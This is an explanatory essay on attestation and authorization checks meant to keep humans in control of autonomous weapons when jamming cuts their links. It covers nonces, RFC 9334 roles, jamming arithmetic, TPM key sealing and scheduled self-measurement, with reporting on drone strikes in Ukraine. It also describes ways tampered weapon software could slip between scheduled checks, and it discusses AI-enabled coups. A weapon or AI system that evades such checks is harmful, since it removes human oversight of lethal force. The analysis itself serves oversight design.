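# Attestation and authorization checks for weapons that are disconnected or jammed

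## What the checks are and what they need from a connection

Attestation and authorization checks are electronic controls that engineers could build into a weapon to keep people in charge of its use. Attestation is signed evidence from a device about the software and settings it is running, for someone else to judge. An authorization check blocks an action inside the weapon unless a valid approval is present. Both come from ordinary computer security and normally depend on exchanging messages with a remote computer, but militaries build many autonomous weapons to keep working when an enemy jams the radio or the weapon goes out of range.

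### One strike with the link up

This example uses a hypothetical armed drone that may not fire without approval. The drone carries a mission computer, which flies it and picks out targets, and a firing circuit, which releases the weapon. It also carries a secure element, a protected chip that holds keys and counters and enforces simple rules on their use. A server on the ground belongs to the approver, the person or body whose signature the drone needs before it may use force.

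A key is a long number that a computer uses to sign messages or check signatures. Signing keys usually come in pairs, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer hands out. A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, because changing a single character makes the check fail. A signature does not show when the signer made it, so an old genuine message passes the check as easily as a new one. Presenting an old message as new is called a replay. One common defence is a nonce, an unpredictable number that is used only once. One side sends the nonce and the other must include it in the signed answer, so the answer cannot be older than the nonce.

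The strike then goes like this:

1. The mission computer identifies a vehicle and sends the server a request with the drone's identity, the target and its location. The secure element adds a nonce, call it A.
2. The server replies with a nonce of its own, B, and a demand for evidence of what the drone is running.
3. The drone measures its software and settings, signs the measurements together with B, and sends them.
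4. A verifier, the party that judges attestation evidence against what the device ought to be running, checks the signature and the nonce and compares the measurements with a list of approved versions. It may be a separate computer or a program on the same server.
5. The approver considers the request and the verifier's result. If the decision is yes, the server signs a credential, a data object that tells the weapon what it may do, and usually where and until when. This one names the drone, the target, a time limit and nonce A.
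6. The secure element checks the credential against the approver's public key, which technicians stored in the chip before launch. It confirms that A is the number it sent and that the other details match. It then allows the firing circuit to close, and discards A so that the same credential cannot work twice.

Four messages cross the link, two in each direction. Nonce B lets the approver reject evidence recorded when the drone's software was still clean, and nonce A lets the drone reject an old approval.

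The firing circuit can verify that somebody used the approver's private key on this request, but not that a person read the request. An approver who signs everything produces signatures just as valid as those of an approver who considers each request carefully. This is a practical concern, as the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, on drone warfare in Ukraine, cites operators who report more engagements than they can meaningfully review.

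### The same strike with the link down

Near the front in Ukraine, weapons normally have no radio link. According to the Lieber Institute, human involvement in an attack there often ends when the drone locks on to its target, hundreds of metres before impact.

The mission computer can still compose its request in step 1 but cannot deliver it. Step 2 fails, so there is no nonce B. Step 3 partly works because the drone can measure itself and sign the result, but without B or some substitute, a later reader could not tell whether the evidence dates from this minute or from last month. Steps 4 and 5 fail. In step 6, the secure element can still check a credential because the public key, nonce A and the rule for comparing them are all on board, but no credential arrives.

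The cryptography still works quite well under jamming, but the drone loses contact with anyone outside it who could examine the evidence or refuse authorization. Improving the chip can't restore that contact. A designer can only arrange for some of those people's work to be done earlier, or hand it to someone who is still within reach.

In computer security, a party that relies on attestation conventionally assumes that a device does not comply until an authentic result shows that it does. Applied to a drone, this convention suggests holding fire without approval. Militaries have reasons to resist that rule. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure, but specifies that minimizing failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible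 level of risk by never ...". Most of the difficulty with these checks arises because a weapon that shuts down when jammed avoids firing without approval, but also lets an enemy disable it with a jammer.

### Attestation and authorization are separate questions

Attestation checks what software a weapon is running, and authorization checks who permitted the act. The two are easy to confuse because they appear together in the example, but a weapon can pass either check and fail the other.

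If an enemy captures the drone intact, its software is still exactly what the army installed. Its attestation evidence is therefore valid, but it should not be allowed to fire. Now suppose somebody has altered the targeting software, and the approver signs a genuine approval for a strike on an armoured vehicle at a crossroads without asking for attestation evidence. The altered software can use that credential to strike a bus instead.

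Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, gave the attestation half its standard vocabulary. Engineers usually call the document RFC 9334. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes technical standards for the internet, although this particular text is informational and not itself a standard. It has three main roles:

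- The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. Here that is the drone.
- The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result.
- The relying party uses that result to decide something, such as whether to allow an operation. Here that is the approver's server.

The drone's firing circuit could be the relying party instead of the server, with the mission computer as the attester. This would follow the closest case to a weapon in RFC 9334, in which a device or program tries to control dangerous equipment, such as a power grid or a chemical process, and the relying party is whatever guards that equipment. When the server is the relying party, bad evidence reaches the approver, who may overlook it or sign anyway. The firing circuit would instead keep the weapon locked until a verifier had approved its software, regardless of the approver's decision.

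A verifier has reason to believe a machine's account of itself because the part under inspection does not write the account. Birkholz and colleagues separate the environment that takes measurements from the environment it measures, and they describe a chain of these measurements. Code in read-only memory, which an attacker cannot easily change, measures the small program that starts the computer. That program measures the core of the operating system before starting it, and the chain can continue up to the applications. Each layer measures the next one and cannot change the record of its own measurement. Nothing measures the first link in the chain, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer to vouch for the hardware and the key inside it.

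Even when attestation works, a match with the approved list shows only that the drone runs the intended software. If that software mistakes tractors for tanks, the drone will still pass. Birkholz and colleagues write of devices in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and they point out that a device may change immediately after it produces its evidence. They also say that a healthy device is not necessarily an authorized one. For example, a company may want only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer.

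An authorization check only enforces somebody else's decision. A proposal for engineering conditions on weapons from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, likewise separates enforcing a decision from making one, and is explicitly not meant to give software "legal command authority".

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Whether a weapon needs a link depends partly on how much it does on its own. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one is supposed to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". A specific target group means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a type of target such as a model of tank.

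By these definitions, the drone in the example is semi-autonomous if an operator chose that vehicle. If the approver only unlocks the weapon for an hour over a valley and the drone finds tanks to attack by itself, it is an autonomous weapon, even though a person had to unlock it. The semi-autonomous class also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on their own after launch, so a semi-autonomous weapon can have no link to an operator when it strikes.

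The policy also has an intermediate type, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, whose operators can step in and end an engagement. This supervision resembles an authorization check but has the opposite effect when communications fail. A supervised weapon can carry on because its operators can no longer tell it to stop, whereas a strict authorization check stops the weapon because approval can't reach it.

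The operator, at least, has to be human. The 2012 version of the directive referred to a "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person. A server that signs approvals automatically would not count as an operator.

American policy also uses the word "approval" for officials' decisions about a type of weapon. Apart from listed exceptions, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The directive does not require the weapon to check for a signature before each strike.

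The directive's wording may change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Senator Gallego's letter to the Pentagon (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which would put the deadline in early September.

### Who the check is supposed to stop

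The least controversial purpose is to stop an enemy from using a captured weapon. The captor has the hardware and plenty of time, but not the approver's private key, and the army can decline to sign. The US Department of Defense already requires anti-tamper mechanisms in proportion to the harm that could follow if "unauthorized parties" interfered with a weapon. An enemy could also have uses for the weapon outside its own battles. Gallego asks how the Pentagon is guarding against foreign manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, and whether adversaries want such incidents so that the United States loses its bases and overflight rights in allied countries.

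A rogue crew is harder to stop because its members have lawful access to the weapon, know the procedures, and may hold the maintenance tools. The check helps by requiring approval from someone elsewhere, such as at a higher headquarters, so that the crew cannot fire the weapon alone. At present the directive addresses this danger mostly by requiring people to use such weapons with care and within the law of war, but a rogue crew is already ignoring those duties.

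Another idea is that people other than the commander should be able to refuse authorization. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, and names heads of state and military officials among the likeliest to try. This is partly because coups have usually needed many people's cooperation, whereas an AI workforce could be loyal to its leaders alone. Making the AI obedient does not help. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that a perfectly aligned system is still a catastrophe if it serves a commander who wants to take over the country. An authorization check could restore some of the need for other people's cooperation if the weapon required a signature from, for example, a court or a legislative committee.

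This last purpose treats the weapon's owner as a possible adversary. It is good security against a captor for the army to generate the keys, keep the list of approved software, run the verifier and replace broken chips, but each of those powers also gives the army's own leadership a way around the check. In RFC 9334, the verifier's owner sets the policy for judging evidence, so a commander who owns the verifier can have it approve anything. The commander's side also runs the radios, and could cut the link on purpose if the weapon's offline rules were looser. The language about unauthorized parties doesn't cover this threat, because a commander is authorized.

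Computer security researchers have some experience with untrusted owners. Birkholz and colleagues note that the user of a mobile phone often must not be able to extract the keys inside it, and that a manufacturer may want to hide a machine-learning model from the customer who bought the device. But a government has roughly the power to order its weapons built differently, which a phone user lacks. Arms control offers a closer precedent. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) described how treaty organizations monitor declared weapons with tamper-proof devices, backed by on-site inspections and forensic analysis. Unlike a remote verifier, which receives only messages, those inspectors can examine the hardware.

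From here on, we assume that the check is present in the weapon and that its hardware resists tampering by a crew with ordinary tools. Either assumption can fail. A government can leave the check out of its weapons or remove it at the next refit, and a well-funded laboratory with a captured weapon and enough time may get past the hardware's protections.

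## How long weapons are cut off, and what still gets through

An authorization check has to work without its approver only while the weapon is out of contact or its link is too poor to carry the messages. Most of the public evidence on how long this lasts comes from the war in Ukraine. The periods range from the last few seconds of a flight to nearly all of it.

### How weapons lose contact

Jamming is the usual cause of lost connections near the front. A jammer broadcasts noise on a drone's frequencies, so the drone's receiver can no longer pick out the operator's signal. Michael Carey, writing for the Lieber Institute, cites estimates of a belt 15 to 25 kilometres deep where drones make movement extremely dangerous, and says jamming inside it routinely cuts the operator's link.

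Many Ukrainian drones deal with this through target lock. The operator marks a target on the video feed, and onboard software tracks it and steers the drone towards it. If the video or command channel then fails, the drone continues to the same target. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that operators often lose the signal before impact. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, a Spanish account of the same interview, places the locked phase in the last seconds of the flight.

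A weapon can also lose its link without enemy interference. The Hornet, an American-designed attack drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply lines, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. Steep dives and sharp turns can break the antenna's contact with the satellite, so the drone's attack maneuvers could cut off an approver who wanted one more look just before impact.

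Satellite links now face jamming too. Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine’s drones* (2026) describes a Russian system that transmits between 14 and 14.5 GHz. Starlink terminals use that band to send data up to the satellite, so the jamming interferes with the video, approval requests and attestation evidence that a drone sends. Data coming down to the drone travels on other frequencies, so in principle one direction can fail while the other keeps working, although an ordinary Starlink session needs both.

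The company that runs a link can also cut it off, without any jamming. Russia began fitting Starlink terminals to its drones at scale around January 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, and SpaceX blocked Russian users on 1 February. Euromaidan Press dates the block to late January and reports that Russian command and control collapsed across the front.

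Fibre-optic drones don't need a radio link, because they exchange data with the operator through a thin glass fibre that they trail behind them. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that they now account for 70% of the drones that the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The figure doesn't cover the rest of Ukraine's military. Such a drone could keep up the full exchange with an approver until impact, unless the fibre snaps. But it can't fly further than the fibre reaches, so a weapon meant for targets hundreds of kilometres away still needs radio or has to do without a link.

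### Whether people still choose the targets

Carey argues that the requirement for a human to approve every lethal engagement is "effectively dead". Such approval needs a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and he thinks the war has undermined all three. He allows exceptions, such as fibre-optic drones and areas without much jamming. He objects to making per-strike approval the main safeguard when electronic warfare removes the conditions for it. He would rather have commanders approve levels of autonomy for marked areas of a map.

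In most of the reporting from Ukraine, people still choose the targets. Zhluktenko said that every system now on the battlefield has a human in the loop to a significant degree. Ukraine's defence ministry described technology that automates 95% of an interceptor drone's engagement cycle but leaves the operator to pick the target and order the attack. Defense Daily reported that Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, told a webinar that drones that work with little or no human intervention still fall short of their promise.

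These accounts conflict less than they seem to. With target lock, the operator chooses the target while the link works, and the link fails afterwards. An authorization check could happen at lock-on, while the approver is still in contact, and the weapon would only have to keep a valid approval for the rest of the dive. Once the link fails, however, the approver could not call off the strike if, for example, a bus pulled up beside the target. Neither checking at lock-on nor a better link would help operators who face more engagements than they can review.

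Target lock doesn't cover cases where software picks the target after contact is lost. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian expert describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it searches for and identifies the target without contact. The expert warns that a navigation error on a 200-kilometre flight could make such a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. The Hornet may already work somewhat like this. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* repeats claims that it identifies targets automatically, but says the precise role of its AI is very difficult to establish.

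In the best-known case, Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, one of them 4,300 kilometres away, with dozens of small drones that its agents had reportedly smuggled into Russia on trucks. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that the attack destroyed or damaged as many as 41 aircraft, and mentions remote pilots in Ukraine. According to Ukraine, some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. If so, people had chosen the bases and routes in advance, but software may have chosen which aircraft to hit.

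That is Ukraine's own account, and it gives no number for the drones that lost contact. The operation was also exceptional. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* cited the Institute for the Study of War's assessment that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale.

A later attack on Kyiv, on 2 December 2026, had worse consequences for civilians. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports nine dead and 47 injured. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia uses, normally search for a target after losing remote guidance and continue until they run out of fuel. This time, he said, Ukrainian jammers had blocked both satellite navigation and radio control over the city, and the drones fell back on their own guidance and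 target acquisition and struck more or less anywhere. He inferred the cause that same day from the pattern of hits, so his explanation may need revision. If he is right, jamming prevented the Russian operators from choosing targets but did not stop the attack.

### The ALMA test in Sweden

In a January 2026 test, the Swedish weapons maker BAE Systems Bofors demonstrated the whole sequence, from search to strike, on one small drone. The test was part of a programme called Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA). A loitering munition is a weapon that flies around an area looking for something to attack. The Swedish AI company Scaleout supplied the software.

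The drone flew over a snow-covered range, found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, people set the parameters and pressed a button to start, and nobody intervened after that. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission took under 320.

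Tom's Hardware also reports that the drone completed the mission without needing communication, and Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises autonomy that does not rely on continuous radio links. But TechRadar reports that the drone had a continuous connection, with a pilot on standby. Both reports can be true, since a drone can have a link without using it. The test is decent evidence that a small onboard computer can find, rank and strike a target under test conditions, but it doesn't show what would happen under jamming, because nobody cut the link. The standby pilot could presumably have stepped in at any moment, a safeguard that jamming removes.

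In a separate test, Scaleout degraded and then cut the connection to a computer in a laboratory in Uppsala, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites a company post of 30 June. The computer went on detecting objects at full speed and stored the results. When the connection returned, it sent the backlog in order of priority, starting with a signal that it was still running and any critical alerts. The test involved sensing only, with no weapon. Applied to a weapon, the same method would let commanders learn about a strike afterwards but not prevent it.

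### Time out of contact

The first row of the table below comes from dividing the distance at which the Hornet acquires a target by its dive speed. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* gives an average distance of 300 to 500 metres, and Euromaidan Press gives a dive speed of 200 to 300 kilometres per hour, so the dive takes from just under 4 seconds to 9 seconds. If the Hornet instead loses its link right after launch, it can be cut off for as long as it can fly, which is up to two hours.

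The other rows come from *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (Campbell, 2026), a preprint on securing military sensor networks that has not been peer reviewed. Its ranges are broad planning categories, not measurements.

| Time out of contact | Device | What still gets through | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 to 9 seconds | Hornet, from lock-on to impact | Nothing, if the link fails at lock-on | Militarnyi for distance, Euromaidan Press for speed |
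| Up to 2 hours | Hornet, if it loses its link at launch | Nothing, if the link stays down | Euromaidan Press |
| Minutes to hours | Drone swarm | Bursts of kilobits per second | Campbell |
| Hours to days | Maritime patrol craft | Kilobits per second, sporadically | Campbell |
| Days to weeks | Ground sensor | Bits per second, when conditions allow | Campbell |

A weapon waiting in the same place as a ground sensor would face the same conditions. Mines are a more extreme case, since many have no communications link and can stay armed for months or longer.

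How long a weapon is cut off affects almost everything else about the check. An approval for a nine-second dive can expire almost at once, but one for a vessel that is away for days has to stay valid while the situation around it changes.

### Why a slow message survives jamming

None of Campbell's categories describes a complete loss of contact, and jamming rarely cuts off all communication at once. Video fails first, and short messages sent slowly can survive much stronger jamming because the receiver has more time to collect each bit.

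Suppose a transmitter can send either video at 5 million bits per second or a message at 100 bits per second. Both use the same power, bandwidth (the width of the frequency band the signal occupies) and modulation (the way the radio turns bits into waves). Each bit of the message lasts 50,000 times as long as a bit of the video, so it arrives with 50,000 times the energy. The receiver needs the energy per bit to exceed the jamming power per hertz by some fixed factor, so the message can get through 50,000 times as much jamming power as the video, or about 47 decibels more (10 × log₁₀(50,000)).

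As a formula, let S be the signal's power at the receiver, J the jammer's power there, W the bandwidth, R the data rate and k the factor that the receiver needs. The link works as long as

J/S ≤ W / (R × k)

With a 10 MHz band and a k of 10, the right-hand side for the video is 10,000,000 / (5,000,000 × 10), or 0.2, so the video is lost once the jamming exceeds a fifth of the signal's power. For the message it is 10,000,000 / (100 × 10), or 10,000, so the message gets through until the jamming exceeds 10,000 times the signal's power.

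In open air, radio power falls with the square of distance, so a jammer that can break the video from 20 kilometres away would have to come within about 90 metres to break the message. Close to the ground, it can fall with the fourth power of distance, and the jammer would then only have to come within about 1.3 kilometres.

Some of the assumptions make the estimate optimistic about the message getting through. The radio has to spread a very slow signal across the full 10 MHz in a pattern the enemy doesn't know. If it used a narrow channel, the jammer could concentrate its power there and most of the advantage would be lost. The receiver has to stay synchronized with a signal far weaker than the noise, without the noise overloading its electronics. The formula also assumes that the jamming is even across the band, and it ignores natural noise.

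The assumption of equal power is only there to make the comparison fair. In practice, the drone sends video to the ground and the ground sends approval to the drone, so the two signals have different transmitters, and their receivers are at different distances from the jammer. The 47 decibels explain why a short message can get through jamming that blocks video, but they don't predict how a particular radio will perform.

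Signing an approval makes it take longer to send over a slow link. A common type of digital signature takes 64 bytes, or 512 bits. A signed approval of 700 bits then has 188 bits left for the weapon's identity, the permitted area and a time limit, which is tight but feasible. Sending the 700 bits at 100 bits per second takes 7 seconds, if that rate counts only useful bits and nothing has to be resent.

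A powerful enough quantum computer could forge signatures of that kind. Post-quantum signatures are designed to resist this, but they are much bigger. One of these, ML-DSA, has a 3,309-byte signature in its middle-strength version. That is 26,472 bits, so the signature alone takes about 4.4 minutes to transmit. A Hornet at cruising speed flies more than 7 kilometres in that time.

Smaller signatures or tags would shorten the message. Campbell lists a compact post-quantum signature of 666 bytes, which would take 53 seconds to send but is harder to implement safely on small processors. For routine reports he instead uses message authentication codes, short tags that both sides compute from a shared secret key. If a weapon relied on such tags for approvals, it would carry that secret key instead of a public key, and a captor who extracted the key could forge approvals.

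A live exchange with an approver, like the one in the hypothetical strike, requires the drone to sign its evidence and the server to sign the credential. With ML-DSA, those two signatures alone would take nearly 9 minutes to send at 100 bits per second. The approver would presumably also want to see the target, and even a small 20-kilobyte picture would take about 27 minutes. A link this slow can therefore carry a decision, but hardly any of the information a person would need to make a good one.

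### Approvals and cancellations by one-way broadcast

A slow link can be one-way, with a transmitter broadcasting messages and the weapon only listening. A weapon that never transmits gives the enemy no signal to trace. In the Second World War, Admiral Dönitz required a radio report from every German submarine every night, and the Allies used those transmissions to locate the submarines and steer convoys around them, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. American missile submarines therefore stay silent on patrol and receive their orders, including any order to launch, without replying.

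A receive-only weapon can't perform much of the live check. It can't send a nonce, so it needs something like a clock or a counter to recognize a replay. It also can't send attestation evidence.

The sender also can't tell whether the message arrived. Repeating it helps against random losses. If each transmission has a 30% chance of getting through, at least one of ten will arrive about 97% of the time. But that assumes the attempts fail independently, and a weapon behind a hill or next to a jammer may miss all ten for the same reason. A government that broadcasts a cancellation just before a ceasefire can't truthfully assure the other side that the weapons have received it.

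A cancellation also has to arrive before impact. A 700-bit message takes 7 seconds to send and the Hornet's final dive lasts about 4 to 9 seconds, so an approver who spots a problem after lock-on will often be too late. A cancellation could be much shorter than an approval because it doesn't need to describe anything. Before launch, technicians could store the hash of a secret random number in the weapon. The hash is easy to compute from the number, but recovering the number from the hash is practically impossible. To cancel, the approver would broadcast the number, and the weapon would compute its hash and compare it with the stored one. A 128-bit number takes 1.3 seconds to send, but it won't arrive if the dive has already broken the antenna's contact with the satellite.

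Blocking an approval has the opposite effect of blocking a cancellation. If a weapon may fire only after it receives an approval, blocking the approval helps whoever wants the weapon stopped, usually the people it would have hit. The Blaze, an interceptor drone from the Latvian company Origin Robotics, is an extreme example. People confirm each engagement, and the drone destroys itself if its link breaks, so an enemy can get rid of it by jamming the link.

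If a weapon already holds an approval and may fire unless a cancellation arrives, anyone who wants it to fire has a motive to block the cancellation. The enemy under attack would normally want the cancellation to get through. Those with a motive to block it are more likely to be on the weapon's own side, such as a crew that rejects a ceasefire or a commander who has just lost a court's permission to strike. An outside power hoping to provoke an atrocity might also want to block it.

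Sending a message slowly makes it harder to jam but does little against insiders. An enemy has to overpower the signal from a distance, while a commander who controls the transmitter can keep the cancellation from going out. Signatures prevent an enemy from forging a cancellation to save himself and a crew from forging an approval, but they don't prevent anyone from blocking a message. If a cancellation is blocked, the weapon receives nothing, just as if nobody had sent one, so it keeps acting under its existing approval.

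## Attestation when no verifier can be reached

If a drone can't send its evidence to a verifier during the mission, a verifier can judge the evidence before launch or after landing, or the drone can carry a verifier on board. Whoever relies on the evidence also needs assurance that it is fresh, meaning recent and not an old report used again.

### Three ways to date the evidence

Nonces, which the live check uses, are the strictest of the three methods in RFC 9334 for showing that evidence is recent, but they need a message in each direction. Omitting them when the link fails would make replay attacks possible. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes an attacker who obtains a report from a healthy device, infects the device and then answers the next request with the old report. Even with a nonce, only the signature is sure to be recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out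 that a device may take its measurements at startup and store them until a verifier makes contact. A drone that regains its link after two hours could therefore send a newly signed report containing measurements that are two hours old.

If the drone and the verifier have synchronized clocks, the drone can include the time in the evidence it signs. The verifier subtracts that time from its own and accepts the evidence if the difference is below a limit. The drone doesn't need to receive any messages during the mission, so it can keep producing dated evidence while disconnected, for someone to read later. But an attacker can replay any evidence younger than the limit, and the limit has to be long enough to cover the drift between the two clocks. The method also needs a clock that nobody can reset, and many protected environments inside processors don't have one of their own.

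With epoch identifiers, a distributor sends a new identifier to drones and verifiers at regular intervals, say every ten minutes, and each drone includes the latest one in its evidence. The drone needs no clock and only has to receive a one-way broadcast. If jamming blocks the broadcast, the drone keeps using the last identifier it received, and a verifier that has received a newer one will reject the drone's evidence as stale. To avoid rejecting genuine evidence, the verifier can accept several recent identifiers. If a broadcast can reach one receiver an hour later than another, the verifier has to accept about six old identifiers, which lets an attacker replay evidence that is about an hour old.

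Whoever runs the transmitter could also delay the broadcasts on purpose. A verifier that receives its identifiers late will accept old evidence as new, and Birkholz and colleagues note that detecting missing or reordered messages doesn't prevent this.

RFC 9334 also allows combinations. A nonce exchange before launch could measure the difference between the drone's clock and the verifier's, and the drone could use timestamps from then on. This is probably the best arrangement for a weapon, because the exchange can happen over a cable.

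### Checking at the launcher

The launcher can carry its own verifier. Just before launch, the verifier runs the usual nonce check over a cable rather than a radio link, which an enemy could jam. It then signs a result with an expiry time, and the weapon carries that result. RFC 9334 calls this the passport model because the weapon, like a traveller, is examined once and then carries a document that others rely on. The firing circuit only has to check the verifier's signature and the expiry time.

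The attestation result describes the weapon at launch. If someone changes the software an hour later, the result may still be genuine and unexpired, but it is no longer true. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020) examine this gap between the time of check and the time of use in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*. Attestation can detect a change that is present when it runs, but it doesn't prevent later changes or show what happened between checks. In their example, someone reprograms a city's electricity sensors to report false readings, then restores the original software just before the scheduled check.

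Jamming gives some protection, because a drone that can't receive the verifier's messages usually can't receive an attacker's either. The drone could still be compromised by something on board that the launch check didn't cover, or by someone who can physically reach it. A launch check is therefore fairly good evidence about a drone's state during a two-hour flight, but poor evidence about the state of a weapon left unattended in a field for weeks.

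The crew also controls the launcher. If crew members can edit the list of approved software, the verifier will pass whatever they load. Ground equipment can also be compromised when the crew is loyal. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a virus that infiltrated American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in 2011. It spread through removable drives, recorded the pilots' keystrokes and survived repeated efforts to remove it. Similar malware in a launcher's verifier could cause it to approve altered weapons.

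### A verifier inside the weapon

Despite its name, remote attestation can take place within a single machine. *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2025), a draft companion to RFC 9334, allows the verifier and attester to be parts of the same device, typically isolated from each other.

In a weapon, the verifier could be a separate arming unit, a small computer wired between the mission computer and the firing circuit. It would hold the list of approved software, run the same check on the mission computer before a strike, and let the circuit close only if the measurements matched. RFC 9334 describes a similar device, a hardware watchdog, which is a protected timer that restarts a computer unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. The arming unit would instead keep the weapon locked if a result were missing.

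The arming unit needs no radio, so it could check right before firing and reduce the gap between the check and firing from an hour to the time the measurement takes. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) reports that measuring 10 megabytes took 0.29 seconds on a board with a 1 GHz processor, and that the time grew in proportion to the amount of memory. At that rate, a gigabyte of software and data would take 29 seconds, several times as long as a Hornet's final dive. A current processor would be much faster, but it would also have to steer the drone while it measured.

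The arming unit is independent of the mission computer, but it relies on a list of approved software chosen by the people who loaded the unit, and nobody can correct that list once the weapon is out of contact. If the army discovers at noon that an approved version mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, a drone that took off with that version at eleven and lost its link will still pass its own check.

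### Keys that only approved software can use

A secure element can enforce a similar rule without comparing measurements against a list. Suppose the firing circuit accepts only commands that carry a tag computed with a secret key. The secure element releases that key to the mission computer only if the computer started with approved software. Altered software might still fly the drone, but it couldn't produce a valid command to fire.

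Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAU*, explain how a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a common type of secure element, does this. The chip has registers that record measurements of the software as it loads. Apart from a reset, the only way to change a register is the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings of bits. After three programs have loaded, the register's value depends on all three and on their order. Altering one program gives a different value, and finding a further entry that would restore the expected value is practically impossible. Before launch, technicians "seal" the key to the value that approved software produces, and the chip releases the key only when the register holds that value.

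In ESAU, a device needs a secret to compute the key for communicating with its owner. A chip in the device keeps this secret sealed and releases it only to unaltered software, so a device with altered software can't complete the exchange. The full system relies on a cloud service that a jammed weapon couldn't reach, but the chip can release a sealed key without a connection.

The register describes the software that loaded. If an attacker takes over an approved program while it is running, the register's value stays the same, and the mission computer may already have the key. Hsu and colleagues mention attacks that change the order in which a program's instructions run but leave the stored software intact. A TPM also doesn't take measurements itself, so the designer has to trust whatever component supplies them.

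Each software update changes the register's value, so someone needs the authority to seal the key again. That person could seal it to any software, and in an army would presumably be under the commander's orders.

### Stored measurements

A drone that returns to base can bring back a record of what it was running. Carpent and colleagues introduced scheduled self-measurement for this kind of situation, where a device spends long periods unattended. Their system, ERASMUS, has two main settings, the measurement interval T_M and the collection interval T_C. At each scheduled time t, the device stores

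M_t = ⟨t, H(mem_t), MAC_K(t, H(mem_t))⟩

Here H(mem_t) is a hash of the device's memory at that time, and the last part is a message authentication code computed with a secret key K that only the measuring code can use. The records can be stored in ordinary memory. Malware could delete or change them, but it couldn't forge replacements without K, so the verifier would notice at the next collection. If the device has room for n records, T_C must be at most n × T_M, or new records will overwrite old ones before anyone collects them.

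Suppose a bomb-dropping drone takes off at 12:00, measures itself every ten minutes and lands two hours later.

| Time | What happens | What the drone stores |
|---|---|---|
| 12:10 | Scheduled measurement | Approved software |
| 12:12 | Altered targeting software replaces the approved version | Nothing |
| 12:15 | The drone drops a bomb | Nothing |
| 12:18 | The approved version returns | Nothing |
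| 12:20 | Scheduled measurement | Approved software |
| 14:00 | Last measurement, then collection | Approved software |

The verifier collects twelve genuine records, from 12:10 to 14:00, and all of them are clean. A six-minute change made at a random time would have a 60% chance of overlapping a measurement, but someone who knows the timetable can avoid every measurement. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest irregular intervals, drawn from a secret random sequence. If the intervals varied evenly between 2 and 18 minutes, the same randomly timed change would have about a 55% chance of detection, slightly lower than with the fixed timetable, but nobody could plan around the measurements without knowing the sequence.

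However, the sequence comes from the key K, which the verifier also has in the basic design. An army that runs its own verifier could therefore work out the timetable or even write false records. ERASMUS can use public-key signatures instead, which would let the private key stay inside the weapon.

Measuring more often would shorten the gaps, but it takes the processor away from other work. On an 8 MHz microcontroller, measuring 10 kilobytes took 7 seconds. Carpent and colleagues consider letting a device abort a measurement during an urgent task and make it up later, but malware could abuse this exception to avoid being measured. A weapon's most urgent task is the attack, so the drone would tend to postpone the measurement during the attack, which an investigator would most want.

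De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon handle the timeline above better by adding a small piece of hardware that logs when program memory last changed and includes the log in the evidence. After landing, the log would show that memory last changed at 12:18, long after the launch check and at a time when nobody had scheduled an update. It wouldn't identify the software that ran before then.

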